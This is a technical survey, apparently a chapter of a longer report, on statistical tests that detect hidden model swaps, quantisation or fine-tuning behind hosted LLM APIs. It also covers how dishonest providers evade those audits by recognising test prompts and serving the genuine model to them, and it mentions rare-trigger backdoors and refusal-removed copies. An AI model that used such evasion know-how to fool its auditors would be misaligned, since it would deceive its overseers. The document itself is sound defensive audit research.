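A test uses a few dozen prompts at most, so it cannot compare the models' answers to every prompt. Testers therefore assume that a change to the weights shifts the answers to nearly all prompts, including those unrelated to the change. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) provide some evidence for this in *Model Equality Testing*. They fine-tuned a model on computer code and could detect the change from the way it continued Wikipedia articles. But the assumption fails for a backdoor that responds only to a rare phrase, which no number of ordinary prompts would expose.

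### Why identical requests give different numbers

One way to test for a changed model is to store an answer and check that the same request still produces it, but on a typical hosted endpoint this check fails even if nobody has changed the model. It fails even at temperature 0, where the model always picks the most probable token and so should give the same answer each time.

The cause is rounding. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000 + 4 + 4. If it adds from left to right, it gets 1,004 each time and rounds it to 1,000. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. The order of addition changes the result, and a language model adds up very long lists of numbers. In Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, adding the same eight numbers in different orders produced 102 different sums.

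The order can vary between identical requests because the size of the batch varies. A server processes several customers' requests together, and the number of requests in the batch affects how the graphics chip (GPU) divides up the long sums. The insurer's numbers therefore depend on how many requests the provider's other customers are sending at that moment. Thinking Machines Lab rejects the common explanation that the order varies because the chip's thousands of processors finish unpredictably. The same matrix multiplication, repeated 1,000 times on one chip, gave exactly the same result each time, and running a language model normally involves no operation that depends on which processor finishes first.

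These tiny differences can have large effects. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four small models at temperature 0 under twelve combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. In the common 16-bit format bfloat16, one reasoning model's accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the twelve set-ups, and the length of its answers varied by about 9,000 tokens. With 32-bit arithmetic, both variations disappeared. Outputs start to differ when two tokens are nearly tied, because a small change can alter which one the model picks, and it then continues from a different text. In one example, "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91% in one set-up, while "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64% in another.

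Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured how token probabilities fluctuated on four models and several kinds of chip. The fluctuations were of similar size for any token with a probability between 0.1 and 0.9, and much smaller near 0 and 1. All the models showed this pattern, so test designers don't have to work out the background noise from scratch for each one.

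Engineers can remove most of this noise with software that adds numbers in the same order at every batch size, and *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) reports that serving frameworks have begun to adopt it. Exact comparison then works, but only if the model, software and chip type stay the same. According to *DiFR* (2025), statistical tests are likely to remain necessary wherever providers use different hardware and software. *API-TAIL* (2026) notes that honest providers also choose different decoding settings and default system prompts. The next section covers tests that must allow for these differences.

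### Trusted weights or the endpoint's own past

The source of a test's reference answers limits what the test can show. A customer who has the published weights of an open model can run them on a trusted machine and compare the answers with the endpoint's. Matching answers are evidence that the endpoint serves the named model.

Nobody outside the company has a closed model's weights, so, as Zhou and colleagues note, a customer can only compare an endpoint's current answers with its earlier ones. This comparison can show that the model has changed, but not which model is running. If a reseller has served a cheaper model since the first day, today's answers will still match last month's. Customers of resellers can partly get around this by collecting reference answers from the developer's own endpoint, if they trust the developer.

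Comparison with past answers is useful for the insurer's claims assistant because the insurer approved whatever system answered its acceptance tests. If it collects the reference answers during those tests, a later alarm means that the endpoint no longer behaves like the system it tested. It would need to collect new reference answers after every change it approves. The insurer can't use either kind of comparison to check its bill, because the answers don't show the number of hidden tokens.

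### Comparing whole answers

Gao and colleagues formulated the problem statistically and named it model equality testing. They prompted models to continue 25 short Wikipedia extracts in five languages. For each prompt, they collected an average of ten continuations from each side of the comparison, sampled at temperature 1 and up to 50 tokens long.

To compare the two piles, they needed a measure of similarity between texts. Exact matches are no use, since two 50-token continuations are almost never identical. They instead counted the positions at which two continuations of the same prompt have the same token. Write *k*(*y*, *y*′) for that count. The test statistic, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), is

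MMD = average *k* within the reference + average *k* within the endpoint − 2 × average *k* between them

Suppose two reference answers agree at 12 positions on average, and so do two endpoint answers. If a reference answer and an endpoint answer also agree at 12, the MMD is 12 + 12 − 24 = 0. If they agree at only 9, it is 12 + 12 − 18 = 6. To find out whether 6 is unusually large, the customer repeatedly draws both sets of answers from the reference and counts how often the MMD is at least 6.

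Across several quantised and watermarked versions of five models, the test had a median power of 77.4% at α = 0.05. Watermarking adds a deliberate statistical pattern to a model's choice of words. The test was much weaker at telling 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones, but this matters little if the difference hardly affects users. It detected fine-tuning more than half the time after one pass through 1,000 training examples. When one model was completely replaced by another, the test had a power of 100%, except between models from the same family. It told Llama 3.1 8B from Llama 3.1 70B only 75% of the time. This exception matters because a smaller model from the same family is an obvious substitute for a provider that wants to save money.

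*AgentProv* (2026) applies the same statistic to the tools a model chooses rather than to its text. Two samples have a similarity of 1 if they come from the same prompt template and show the same tool choice, and 0 otherwise.

Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, moved most of the work to the customer's own machine. Their test sends each of 100 prompts to the endpoint just once and runs it 100 times on trusted reference weights. It then asks how typical the endpoint's answer is among the reference answers:

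1. The reference model ranks all possible tokens at each position of an answer, from most to least probable. The answer's score is the average logarithm of the ranks of the tokens it contains, so an answer full of surprising words scores high.
2. The test finds the fraction *r* of reference answers to the same prompt that score lower than the endpoint's answer, and breaks ties at random. If 63 of 100 score lower, *r* = 0.63.
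3. If both sides run the same model, *r* is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The test sorts the values from all *n* prompts and measures how unevenly they lie, using the Cramér–von Mises statistic

ω² = 1/(12*n*) + Σ [(2*i* − 1)/(2*n*) − *r*₍ᵢ₎]²

where *r*₍ᵢ₎ is the *i*-th smallest value. With four prompts and perfectly even values (0.125, 0.375, 0.625, 0.875), the sum is zero and ω² is 1/48, or about 0.02. If the values are 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, so that every answer is more surprising than the typical reference answer, ω² rises to 0.38.

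The prompts came from real conversations with ChatGPT, and no prompt went to the endpoint twice, so the provider would find it hard to recognise the test. Zhu and colleagues reported power averaged over every possible share of substituted requests, from none to all, which makes their figures look lower than those for a complete swap:

| Change | Rank-based test | MMD test |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit copies of three models | 0.39 to 0.64 | 0.21 to 0.63 |
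| 8-bit copies of the same models | 0.05 to 0.13 | 0.04 to 0.16 |
| Hidden system prompt that removes restrictions (two models) | 0.86 to 0.90 | 0.75 to 0.82 |

With α at 0.05, a detector that raised alarms at random would score 0.05, so both tests mostly missed the 8-bit copies. An 8-bit copy may be so close to the original that few customers would object. When Zhu and colleagues ran the unchanged models on a different type of GPU, the rank-based test raised a false alarm in only 6% to 9% of trials.

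### Log-probability tracking

A sampled token tells the customer which option the model picked, but not how close the others came. Some endpoints also return log probabilities for the most likely tokens, usually between 5 and 20 of them. Chauvin and colleagues showed that one such list, for the first token of the answer to a one-letter prompt, contains enough information to detect very small changes. Their method has four steps:

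1. Send the prompt "x" *N* times in each of two periods, ask for one token of output, and record the log probabilities. If a token is missing from one of the lists, use the lowest value in that list, since the true value can't be higher.
2. For each token, average the log probability over the *N* requests of each period.
3. Take the absolute difference between the two averages for each token, and average these differences over all tokens. The result is the statistic *S*.
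4. Put all 2*N* requests together, split them at random into two groups of *N*, and compute *S* again. Repeat this many times. The p-value is the share of random splits whose *S* is at least as large as the real one.

The last step is a permutation test, which accounts for the fluctuations described above without assuming what causes them. If nothing has changed, the dates on the requests are arbitrary labels, and shuffling them should make no difference.

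Here is an invented example with three tokens and four requests per period:

| Token | Log probabilities in the approved period | Mean | Log probabilities a week later | Mean | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I" | −0.52, −0.50, −0.51, −0.51 | −0.51 | −0.58, −0.56, −0.57, −0.57 | −0.57 | 0.06 |
| "It" | −1.60, −1.62, −1.58, −1.60 | −1.60 | −1.50, −1.48, −1.49, −1.49 | −1.49 | 0.11 |
| "The" | −2.30, −2.34, −2.32, −2.32 | −2.32 | −2.39, −2.37, −2.38, −2.38 | −2.38 | 0.06 |

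*S* = (0.06 + 0.11 + 0.06) / 3 ≈ 0.077

There are 70 ways to split eight requests into two groups of four. A split that puts two requests from each period into each group gives an *S* under 0.02. Only the real split and the same split with the groups swapped reach 0.077, so the p-value is 2/70 ≈ 0.029, and at α = 0.05 the customer raises an alarm. The probability of "I" fell only from about 60% to about 57%, a change that would take thousands of answers to detect from the sampled tokens alone.

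The number of requests also limits how small the p-value can be. With three per period there are only 20 splits, so the p-value can't fall below 2/20 = 0.1, and at α = 0.05 the test would miss even a completely different model. With ten per period, the number Chauvin and colleagues used in their experiments, there are 184,756 splits, and the minimum p-value is too small to matter in practice.

The method needs an endpoint that returns log probabilities. Only 23% of reachable endpoints did so in the paper's check of OpenRouter. A provider can also refuse requests for a single token. A change that affects only later tokens, such as a setting that makes answers shorter at busy times, could leave the first token unchanged.

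### The TinyChange experiment

Chauvin and colleagues built TinyChange, a benchmark of small model changes, to compare tests fairly. They took five open models with between 0.5 and 8 billion parameters and made 58 altered versions of each, 290 in all. They gave some versions between 1 and 512 steps of extra training, with each step on a single conversation. In others they set a fraction of the weights to zero or added random noise to them. They mixed the test prompts with other traffic to imitate a busy server. They compared each altered version with its original 1,000 times, and each original with itself 1,000 times.

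They compared log-probability tracking with model equality testing and with a plain quality check, the accuracy on 100 algebra questions from the benchmark MMLU.

| Test | AUC (95% interval) | Tokens per test, sent and received | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 (0.864–0.958) | 28 and 20 | $0.14 |
| 100 algebra questions | 0.878 (0.802–0.944) | 210,000 and 9,900 | $332 |
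| Model equality testing | 0.670 (0.612–0.731) | 29,000 and 20,000 | $146 |

The intervals of the top two overlap widely, so the difference in cost is more certain than the difference in accuracy. The 0.670 is compatible with the 77.4% from 2024, because most of these changes are far smaller than the ones Gao and colleagues tested. For example, log-probability tracking reached an AUC of 0.9 when about one weight in a thousand was set to zero, while model equality testing reached it only when half of them were.

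The yearly costs are for one sample per prompt per hour, at $3 per million input tokens and $12 per million output tokens. Each test uses ten samples per side, so collecting a new set takes ten hours. A customer who wants a complete new set every hour would pay about ten times as much, or $1.40 a year for log-probability tracking and about $1,500 for model equality testing.

All three tests had difficulty detecting low-rank fine-tuning (LoRA), a popular technique that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them, the product of two thin matrices. Chauvin and colleagues found that LoRA left models much closer to the originals than full fine-tuning did. In the smallest model, one step of full fine-tuning moved the weights by a distance of 1.3 × 10⁻⁵, while one step of LoRA moved them by only 4.3 × 10⁻⁹, about 3,000 times less. It took 256 steps of LoRA to move the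 weights as far as one step of full fine-tuning.

They explain this geometrically. Any update to a weight matrix is a sum of independent components with sizes σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …, and its length is √(σ₁² + σ₂² + …). A rank-8 LoRA update has at most eight components, so at best it reproduces the eight largest components of the full update and is shorter than it.

Low rank can explain only part of the difference. If a matrix has 1,000 components, keeping the eight largest shortens the update by a factor of at most √(1,000/8) ≈ 11, far less than 3,000. The set-up probably accounts for much of the rest, because the LoRA versions changed only the attention layers and were trained at the same very low learning rate as full training, 10⁻⁶. Zhu and colleagues trained LoRA additions of rank 64 at a rate a hundred times higher, and their test detected the change within the first pass through the data. So a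 LoRA update is hard to detect when it is small, but customers shouldn't assume that these tests generally miss LoRA.

TinyChange also contains no quantised copies, altered system prompts or complete swaps, which are among the changes customers worry about most. Its largest model is far smaller than DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which has 552 billion parameters.

### Tests for endpoints that return only text

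Two methods from 2026 need only the text of a single token. One detects small changes in an endpoint over time, and the other checks which model is answering.

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, look for prompts on which the model is undecided. They call these border inputs: prompts for which two or more tokens tie for first place. Consider just two tokens whose raw scores differ by a gap *g*. At temperature *T*, the model picks the leading one with probability

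*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*g*/*T*))

If a change to the model shifts the gap by a small amount δ, then *p* moves by about *p*(1 − *p*)δ/*T*. The variance of a single answer is *p*(1 − *p*), so the squared ratio of signal to noise is

δ² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *T*²

With a tie, *p* is 0.5, and the ratio equals δ²/(4*T*²), which grows without limit as the temperature approaches 0. Without a tie, *p*(1 − *p*) shrinks much faster than *T*², so the ratio falls to 0. The researchers prove this for any number of tokens and almost any direction of change. For example, when *T* = 0.01 and δ = 0.01, a tied token's probability rises from 50% to 73%, and a dozen or so answers will often reveal the change. If the leading token was already ahead by 0.1, its probability rises only from 99.995% to 99.998%, which no affordable test could detect.

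Perfect ties would almost never occur in exact arithmetic. On real servers, coarse rounding produces ties, and changes in load tip near-ties one way and then the other. This noise makes exact comparison unreliable, but it also helps reveal border inputs. Border inputs would presumably be harder to find at temperature 0 on an endpoint that had eliminated the noise, but a customer could simply compare answers exactly there.

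To find border inputs, the customer sends many very short prompts three times each at temperature 0 and keeps those that produce more than one answer. In the laboratory, between 105 and 1,182 of 20,000 prompts qualified, depending on the model. The customer then sends each chosen prompt 50 times to establish a reference, and later sends it a few more times to check for changes. If a prompt that used to produce either of two tokens now always produces the same one, the model has probably changed.

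If a prompt has two equally likely answers, three samples from an unchanged endpoint will all match with probability 2 × 0.5³ = 0.25, so an alarm based on one such prompt would be wrong far too often. The probability of this happening on five such prompts at once is 0.25⁵, or about one in a thousand, if their answers are independent. Requests sent in the same second may not be quite independent because they share the server's load. The researchers used five prompts with three samples each, and averaged the difference between old and new answer frequencies over the five prompts.

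On an extended version of TinyChange with nine models of up to 9 billion parameters, the method reached an AUC of 0.9 with hourly tests costing $2.20 a year. The next-best text-only method, model equality testing at temperature 0, reached 0.61 at the same cost and 0.88 at $67 a year. Testing with border inputs also detected a single step of fine-tuning with an AUC of 0.87. However, border inputs are specific to one model, so the customer has to search for new ones after each approved change, and for some endpoints a short search finds none.

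*One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) identifies language models by their well-known bias when asked to choose something at random. When each was asked 30 times for a random number between 1 and 100, Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time, Claude Sonnet 5 most often 47 and Llama 3.3 most often 53. Bruckner gave 165 models ten such requests (for a number, a letter, a colour, an animal, a coin flip and so on) in English, Russian, Chinese and Arabic, and collected 15 or 30 answers for each of the 40 combinations of task and language.

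The distance between two sets of answers is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. With *A* as the average of the two answer distributions *P* and *Q*, it is

JSD(*P*, *Q*) = ½ Σ *P* log₂(*P*/*A*) + ½ Σ *Q* log₂(*Q*/*A*)

where the sums run over all possible answers. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 if they have no answer in common. If one model says "heads" 90% of the time and another 60%, it comes to about 0.09. The median for a single combination was 0.075 between two halves of the same model's answers, and 0.489 between different models.

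To verify a model's claimed identity, the customer averages the divergence over the combinations and accepts the claim if the result is below a threshold. Bruckner reports the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where false alarms and missed swaps are equally frequent. This rate was 7.3% with all 40 combinations and 10.6% with eight combinations, which take about 120 requests. A check with 16 combinations costs between a few hundredths of a cent and a few cents.

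An error rate of 7.3% means the test would wrongly reject about one honest endpoint in fourteen, so it is better suited to choosing which endpoints to investigate than to cutting them off automatically. The figure is also somewhat too low, because both halves of a model's answers came from the same collection. When the trusted reference came from a different host, the AUC fell from 0.971 to 0.880. The experiment did not include altered copies of the same model, such as a 4-bit version or one with its refusals removed, so the error rates apply only to swaps between separately released models.

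Hidden reasoning is an obstacle to both methods. If a model reasons before it answers and the provider hides that reasoning, the customer never sees the first token the model produces. Bruckner excluded models whose reasoning can't be turned off, and the border-input search failed on two endpoints that hid their reasoning. A customer of such a model may have to compare whole answers instead, which costs more.

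### What an alarm leaves open

None of these tests identifies the cause of a change. New weights, lower precision, an added line in the system prompt, a software update and a different type of GPU can all shift the same statistic. Faults can shift it too. According to the border-input paper, infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 degraded Claude's answers for weeks before anyone detected them, and at the peak affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

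Some detected differences have trivial causes. When Zhu and colleagues tried their tests on a hosted copy of Mistral 7B, the MMD test flagged it in every trial, while the rank-based test rarely did. The host was leaving out the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every character by one position. After the researchers restored the space, the MMD test flagged the endpoint in only about a fifth of trials.

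As that case shows, a second test that responds to different things can narrow down the cause. After an alarm from log-probability tracking, the insurer could send the refusal probes described earlier, which would expose a copy with its refusals removed. For an open model, it could run 4-bit and 8-bit copies itself and see which best matches the endpoint. It could also read the provider's change log or ask the provider, although the provider may not answer. When Chauvin and colleagues wrote to four hosts about suspected changes, two never replied and the other two said they could not share details.

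## Laboratory tests with permitted changes, partial swaps and evasive providers

The tests in the previous section work best when one altered model answers every request under the same settings as the original. But real providers can send only some requests to a cheaper model, change a setting that the customer allows them to change, or recognise a test and answer it with the genuine model. Researchers have recreated each situation in the laboratory, where they know which model answered.

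*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes four options for a provider that wants to save money without getting caught. It can serve a quantised copy, send a random share of requests to a substitute, answer well-known test prompts with the genuine model, or withhold information that a test needs, such as log probabilities. Quantised copies alone defeated some simple checks. Text classifiers trained to tell four models from their 8-bit copies, with 10,000 training answers per version, had an accuracy near 50%, the level of chance. Classifiers of the same kind reach about 98% when telling different models apart. Asking the models to identify themselves didn't help either, because they gave their family and developer but hardly ever their correct size or precision.

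### Swaps that affect only some requests

Let *P* be the honest model's distribution of answers, *R* the substitute's, and ε the share of requests that go to the substitute. (This ε is unrelated to the tolerance in the definition of service integrity.) The customer then receives answers from the mixture

*Q* = (1 − ε)*P* + ε*R*

The swap is complete when ε = 1. As ε falls, a test that compares whole collections of answers quickly loses power. The difference between *Q* and *P* is ε times the difference between *R* and *P*, and the MMD measures a squared difference, so it shrinks with ε². In the earlier invented example, a complete swap gave an MMD of 6. Swapping one request in five would give 0.2² × 6 = 0.24, which would be hard to distinguish from sampling noise.

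Cai and colleagues tested partial swaps by mixing answers from each of two 70-billion-parameter Llama models with answers from its 8-bit copy. When the copy supplied only 20% of the answers, the power of model equality testing fell to about 5%. That was also the false-alarm rate, so the test flagged the mixture about as often as it flagged the original model.

*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) proposes a method called IRIS that examines answers one at a time. Like Bruckner's test, it relies on each language model being bad at randomness in its own way.

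1. The tester asks the honest model and a library of possible substitutes for random strings, such as 16 coin flips or eight digits.
2. A classifier learns from these answers to estimate the probability that a given answer came from the honest model.
3. The tester sets a threshold that only a small share of the honest model's answers, say 5%, fail to meet. Any answer below it counts as atypical.
4. The tester sends the same requests to the endpoint and raises an alarm if it returns more atypical answers than the honest rate can explain.

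Suppose 5% of the honest model's answers are atypical and 60% of the substitute's are. If the provider swaps 30% of requests, the expected rate is

(1 − ε) × honest rate + ε × substitute's rate = 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.60 = 0.215

or 21.5%. Solving the same equation for ε gives an estimate of how much the provider swaps:

ε = (observed − honest) / (substitute − honest) = (0.215 − 0.05) / (0.60 − 0.05) = 0.3

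The observed rate will vary around 21.5% from sample to sample. With 80 answers, its standard error is about 4.6 percentage points, so a 95% interval for ε runs from roughly 0.14 to 0.46. Zhang and colleagues saw a similar spread in three live streams where a known substitute supplied 30% of the answers. The method estimated 0.26, 0.30 and 0.43. If the substitute isn't in the library, its rate of atypical answers is unknown but can't exceed 1. Putting 1 into the formula gives (0.215 − 0.05) / (1 − 0.05) ≈ 0.17, a lower bound on the substitute's share.

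The main experiment used 17 models on OpenRouter and 80 answers per test. Each model served in turn as the claimed model and as the substitute, which makes 272 pairs. For the 218 pairs that differed enough, the mean power at ε = 0.3 was 0.85 with a false-alarm rate of 0.017. The researchers also repeated the experiment with the substitute missing from the library, on 198 pairs:

| Share of requests swapped | Alarms, substitute in the library | Alarms, substitute not in the library |
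|---|---|---|
| None (false alarms) | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| 5% | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| 10% | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| 30% | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| 50% | 0.96 | 0.91 |

The restriction to pairs that differ enough excludes 54 of the 272 pairs. Many of these are obvious choices for a swap because the models are close relatives (different sizes of Qwen3, two models of the GPT-4 series, or Google's Gemini and Gemma). At ε = 0.3, the test reached a power of at least 0.95 on 64% of the remaining 218 pairs, which is only about half of all 272.

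The false-alarm rate also varied widely between pairs, despite its low average. It was above 5% for 7.8% of the pairs and reached 56% for the worst one. High rates occurred mainly in pairs where a small sample of honest answers happened to contain no atypical ones, so the test assumed that honest answers were never atypical. A stricter version of the test cut the average to 0.65% but lowered power to 0.78, and the worst pair still had a rate of 39%. A customer should therefore measure the false-alarm rate for its own model before acting on an alarm.

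Detecting a swap takes many more answers when the substitute handles only a small share ε of requests. If 5% of the honest model's answers and 60% of the substitute's are atypical, as in the example, an 85% chance of detection with a 1% false-alarm rate requires about 30 answers at ε = 0.3, 225 at ε = 0.1 and 800 at ε = 0.05. The number grows almost in proportion to 1/ε². Zhang and colleagues show that it can grow in proportion to only 1/ε if the honest model practically never gives an atypical answer, because a single one then justifies an alarm. At ε = 0.1, if 60% of the substitute's answers are atypical, the chance of seeing at least one in 50 requests is 1 − (1 − 0.1 × 0.6)⁵⁰ ≈ 0.95. But to run that test with a false-alarm rate of 5%, the tester would first have to collect about 3,000 answers from the honest model without finding an atypical one.

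The random strings did reveal some quantised copies. 4-bit copies of Qwen3 gave answers atypical of the 16-bit version 35% of the time for the model with 0.6 billion parameters, 74% for 1.7 billion and 100% for 4 billion. These models are very small by current standards, and the experiment didn't include the 8-bit copies that the text classifiers had failed to recognise.

*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test for resellers, or "relays", that also estimates the share. The test sends five simple multiple-choice prompts to an endpoint 50 times each. For each prompt, it compares the answer counts with 1,000 stored reference answers using Pearson's chi-squared test, then combines the five p-values. In a study of 16 models, these 250 requests clearly separated complete swaps from honest service. An audit cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents for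 the four models in the cost analysis.

Miao and colleagues tested partial swaps in simulation. When half the requests went to a substitute, the estimate of that share was typically off by 0.06 with 250 requests and by less than 0.02 with 2,500. The simulated answers came from the same stored frequencies that the estimator used, so the substitute was always in the library and behaved exactly as expected. Errors would presumably be larger on a real endpoint.

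### Permitted changes that look like swaps

The approved baseline *A* often permits several configurations. Most tests compare an endpoint with only one of them, so an honest provider that uses another can fail the test.

*AgentProv* shows that changing only the system prompt can make these tests report a different model. It tried three system prompts on each of five small models, without changing their weights: a single space, "You are a helpful assistant." and a customer-service prompt of about 50 tokens. Model equality testing reported a different model in 10 of the 15 cases, and the rank-based test did so in 8. The single space alone triggered a false alarm from model equality testing for three of the five models.

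AgentProv's own test gave one false alarm in the 15 cases. It offers the model several tools that do the same job, such as three calendar tools with different names, and records which one the model picks. Extra instructions change a model's wording more readily than its preference among equivalent tools. With 20 such tasks and 50 answers to each, the test also distinguished every pair among 36 open models (630 pairs), for less than a dollar per endpoint.

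Whether an alarm triggered by a hidden system prompt is false depends on the baseline. For the insurer's claims assistant, any instruction the provider adds is itself a violation, so the alarm would be useful even though it reports the wrong cause. For a buyer of a finished coding assistant, the provider's instructions are part of the product, so the same alarm would be false.

Other harmless-looking settings cause the same problem. Miao and colleagues made 26 configuration changes while the endpoint kept serving the claimed model. When they told DeepSeek's Flash model to answer directly, in lower case, in JSON (a structured data format) or with equal probability for each option, their test wrongly flagged it 99% to 100% of the time. Claude Sonnet 5.5 had a lower false-alarm rate, at most 31% after minor changes.

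The most thorough attempt to solve this problem is *CertClaim*, a method for coding assistants whose providers control the sampling settings, reasoning mode, hidden prompts and numerical format. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran the open model Qwen3.5-27B in nine configurations that a provider could legitimately use. Comparing each honest service with the default configuration alone led to a false accusation in 68.6% of audits. Comparing the same evidence with all nine configurations reduced this to 1.4%. For seven other models, the false accusation rate ranged from 5.6% to 86.8% with the first approach and from 0% to 7.1% with the second.

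The one-configuration test raises more false alarms with more data. Across the open models, the average false-alarm rate for evidence from coding sessions rose from 23.7% to 37.0% when the number of coding tasks quadrupled. This happens because the endpoint differs from the default configuration, and a larger sample makes that difference easier to detect.

If a customer tolerates larger differences from the default to avoid flagging permitted configurations, the test can miss most substitutes. Lu and colleagues found that three of the permitted configurations lay 4.6 to 13.5 standardised units from the default, while three altered copies of the model lay only 1.7 to 3.1 units away. A tolerance wide enough for every permitted configuration caught none of those three copies and only 26.3% of all substitutes.

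Their solution is a deployment contract, a finite list of the configurations that the provider may use. It corresponds to the part of *A* that covers the model and its provider-controlled settings. The tester collects reference behaviour and computes a p-value for each listed configuration. The tester raises an alarm only if every configuration is rejected, meaning that the largest p-value is at most 0.05. An honest provider is using one of the listed configurations, and the test rejects that one at most 5% of the time, so the overall false-alarm rate can't exceed 5%. This guarantee requires the provider to stay in one configuration during the audit.

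The method combines evidence from ordinary coding sessions with evidence from separate short requests. The session evidence includes the order in which the assistant inspects, edits and tests files, the number and length of its calls, and, for open models, the probability of its tokens under the claimed weights. The short requests include a version of the rank-based test.

It also matters how the tester combines the evidence. Here is an invented case in which the contract allows a reasoning mode to be on or off:

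| Configuration | p-value from coding sessions | p-value from short requests | Combined p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning on | 0.40 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Reasoning off | 0.002 | 0.30 | 0.004 |

No honest provider runs both configurations at once, so the method tests both kinds of evidence against the same configuration. It takes the smaller p-value in each row and doubles it, because two p-values give two chances of a false alarm. The largest combined value is 0.004, so the tester rejects the provider's claim. A looser rule would compare each kind of evidence with the configuration that fits it best. The substitute would pass under that rule, because the coding sessions would fit "on" and the short requests would fit "off". In one experiment with a 4-bit copy that ran in a permitted configuration, the stricter rule caught every case, while the looser rule caught two-thirds.

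The method had an average AUC of 0.992 across 18 combinations of claimed model, coding software and task collection. None of six earlier tests exceeded 0.77. One of the substitutes was a copy of Qwen3.5-27B with its refusals removed, the same kind of alteration as in the Prime Intellect swap. Model equality testing did worse than guessing on this copy, even after Lu and colleagues calibrated it on all nine configurations. Using one batch of coding sessions detected the copy in only 22.5% of trials, whereas using the full combination detected it in every trial.

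Calibrated in the same way, AgentProv's tool-choice test on its own perfectly distinguished Qwen3.5-27B from all its substitutes, but it did much worse on the coding model Devstral. Which test works depends on the claimed model, and a customer can't know before the audit which one that will be.

Lu and colleagues also got worse results from the tool-choice test than its developers did. Their re-implementation flagged 20% of honest services even in the default configuration, probably because it doesn't allow for variation between sessions. The one false alarm in 15 cases is therefore weak evidence of a low false-alarm rate elsewhere.

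The new method missed many cases when the researchers blended Devstral with its predecessor, using at most 25% of the older weights. The blend differed less from the genuine model than the permitted configurations did. The researchers prove that no test with a controlled false-alarm rate can reliably detect a substitute that behaves almost exactly like a permitted configuration. Adding configurations to the contract can only make detection harder, which is a good reason to keep the baseline narrow.

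The results for closed models also depend on a commercial gateway, which supplied both the reference answers and the substitutes. The experiment shows that the method can tell apart the models behind the gateway's labels, but it can't prove that each label was right.

The insurer would need only a short contract, listing what the provider can change unseen, such as the numerical format. The insurer chooses the temperature and system prompt itself, so it can compare each answer with a reference collected under the same settings. But the evidence from coding sessions would not help the insurer, which would have to develop an equivalent for claims letters.

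### Providers that recognise the test

The estimates so far are based on test requests, which a dishonest provider can handle differently from ordinary ones. Suppose the provider swaps the model for 30% of ordinary requests but recognises four out of five test requests and answers them with the genuine model. Only 0.2 × 0.3 = 6% of test requests then reach the substitute. In the earlier example, the rate of atypical answers falls from 21.5% to 0.94 × 0.05 + 0.06 × 0.60 = 8.3%. The estimator returns 0.06, which is correct for the test requests, although the substitute handles 30% of the insurer's letters.

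Cai and colleagues argue that this defeats any audit that uses fixed, well-known prompts, such as a public benchmark. Tests that ask for random numbers or simple choices, such as 16 coin flips, are also easy to spot because few customers make such requests. Zhang and colleagues reworded their requests and found that models kept their characteristic patterns, so a tester can vary the wording. But they consider the main open threat to be a provider that recognises the purpose of a request however it is worded. Miao and colleagues also leave this problem to future work.

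Lu and colleagues simulated a provider that answered half of the short test requests with the genuine Qwen3.5-27B. Detection fell from 100% to 15% for a 4-bit copy, and to 10% for a copy edited to preserve the model's behaviour. Substitutes that also behaved differently in coding sessions were still caught every time, because those sessions look like normal work.

A provider can recognise a test even when it consists of coding sessions. A simple text classifier trained on ten earlier audits identified at least 99.6% of new ones built from invented programming tasks, while wrongly flagging 1% of other traffic. When the tasks were real problem reports from the same software projects as the ordinary traffic, it identified at most 1.1%, about the rate expected by chance. The insurer could therefore test with fictitious claims in its usual format, which would be much harder to recognise than its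 refusal probes.

A provider might instead try to make the substitute imitate the genuine model. In *AgentProv*, instructions to imitate the larger model's tool choices failed for both substitutes, even with examples of those choices. Fine-tuning a smaller model on the larger one's choices worked for the tasks in the training data but failed on new ones (p = 0.013). A provider that recognises a task and knows how the genuine model responds to it can reproduce the right pattern of answers and avoid detection. *AgentProv* proposes keeping some tasks private and replacing them regularly, which takes little effort because they are ordinary requests to use a tool.

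Mixing in genuine answers evaded the tool-choice test better than imitation did. When GPT-4o-mini posed as GPT-4o, the test accepted the endpoint once half of the answers were genuine. For the corresponding GPT-5.4 models, 40% was enough. The developers note that serving so many genuine answers limits the savings, but a customer might care more that half of its requests could go to the wrong model. The combined method of Lu and colleagues did better. With one batch of tasks, it detected 71% to 100% of services that swapped a quarter of their traffic, or 30% of it for closed models, depending on the claimed model.

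Very rare swaps set a limit that no improvement in the tests can remove. If a provider swaps each request with probability ε, a test of *N* requests contains no substituted answer at all with probability (1 − ε)^*N*. Lu and colleagues show that the power of a test with false-alarm rate α is therefore at most

α + 1 − (1 − ε)^*N*

For ε = 0.01, *N* = 50 and α = 0.05, this is 0.05 + 1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.44, however different the two models are.

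### Which complications have an adequate reply

Tests can deal adequately with permitted changes if the customer can list the permitted configurations and collect reference answers for each, although this takes work and an incomplete list leads to false accusations again. They can also detect partial swaps adequately when the models are clearly different and the provider swaps at least about a quarter of the requests. If the provider swaps fewer, the customer has to pay for many more requests, and if the substitute is closely related to the approved model, even a large budget may not be enough.

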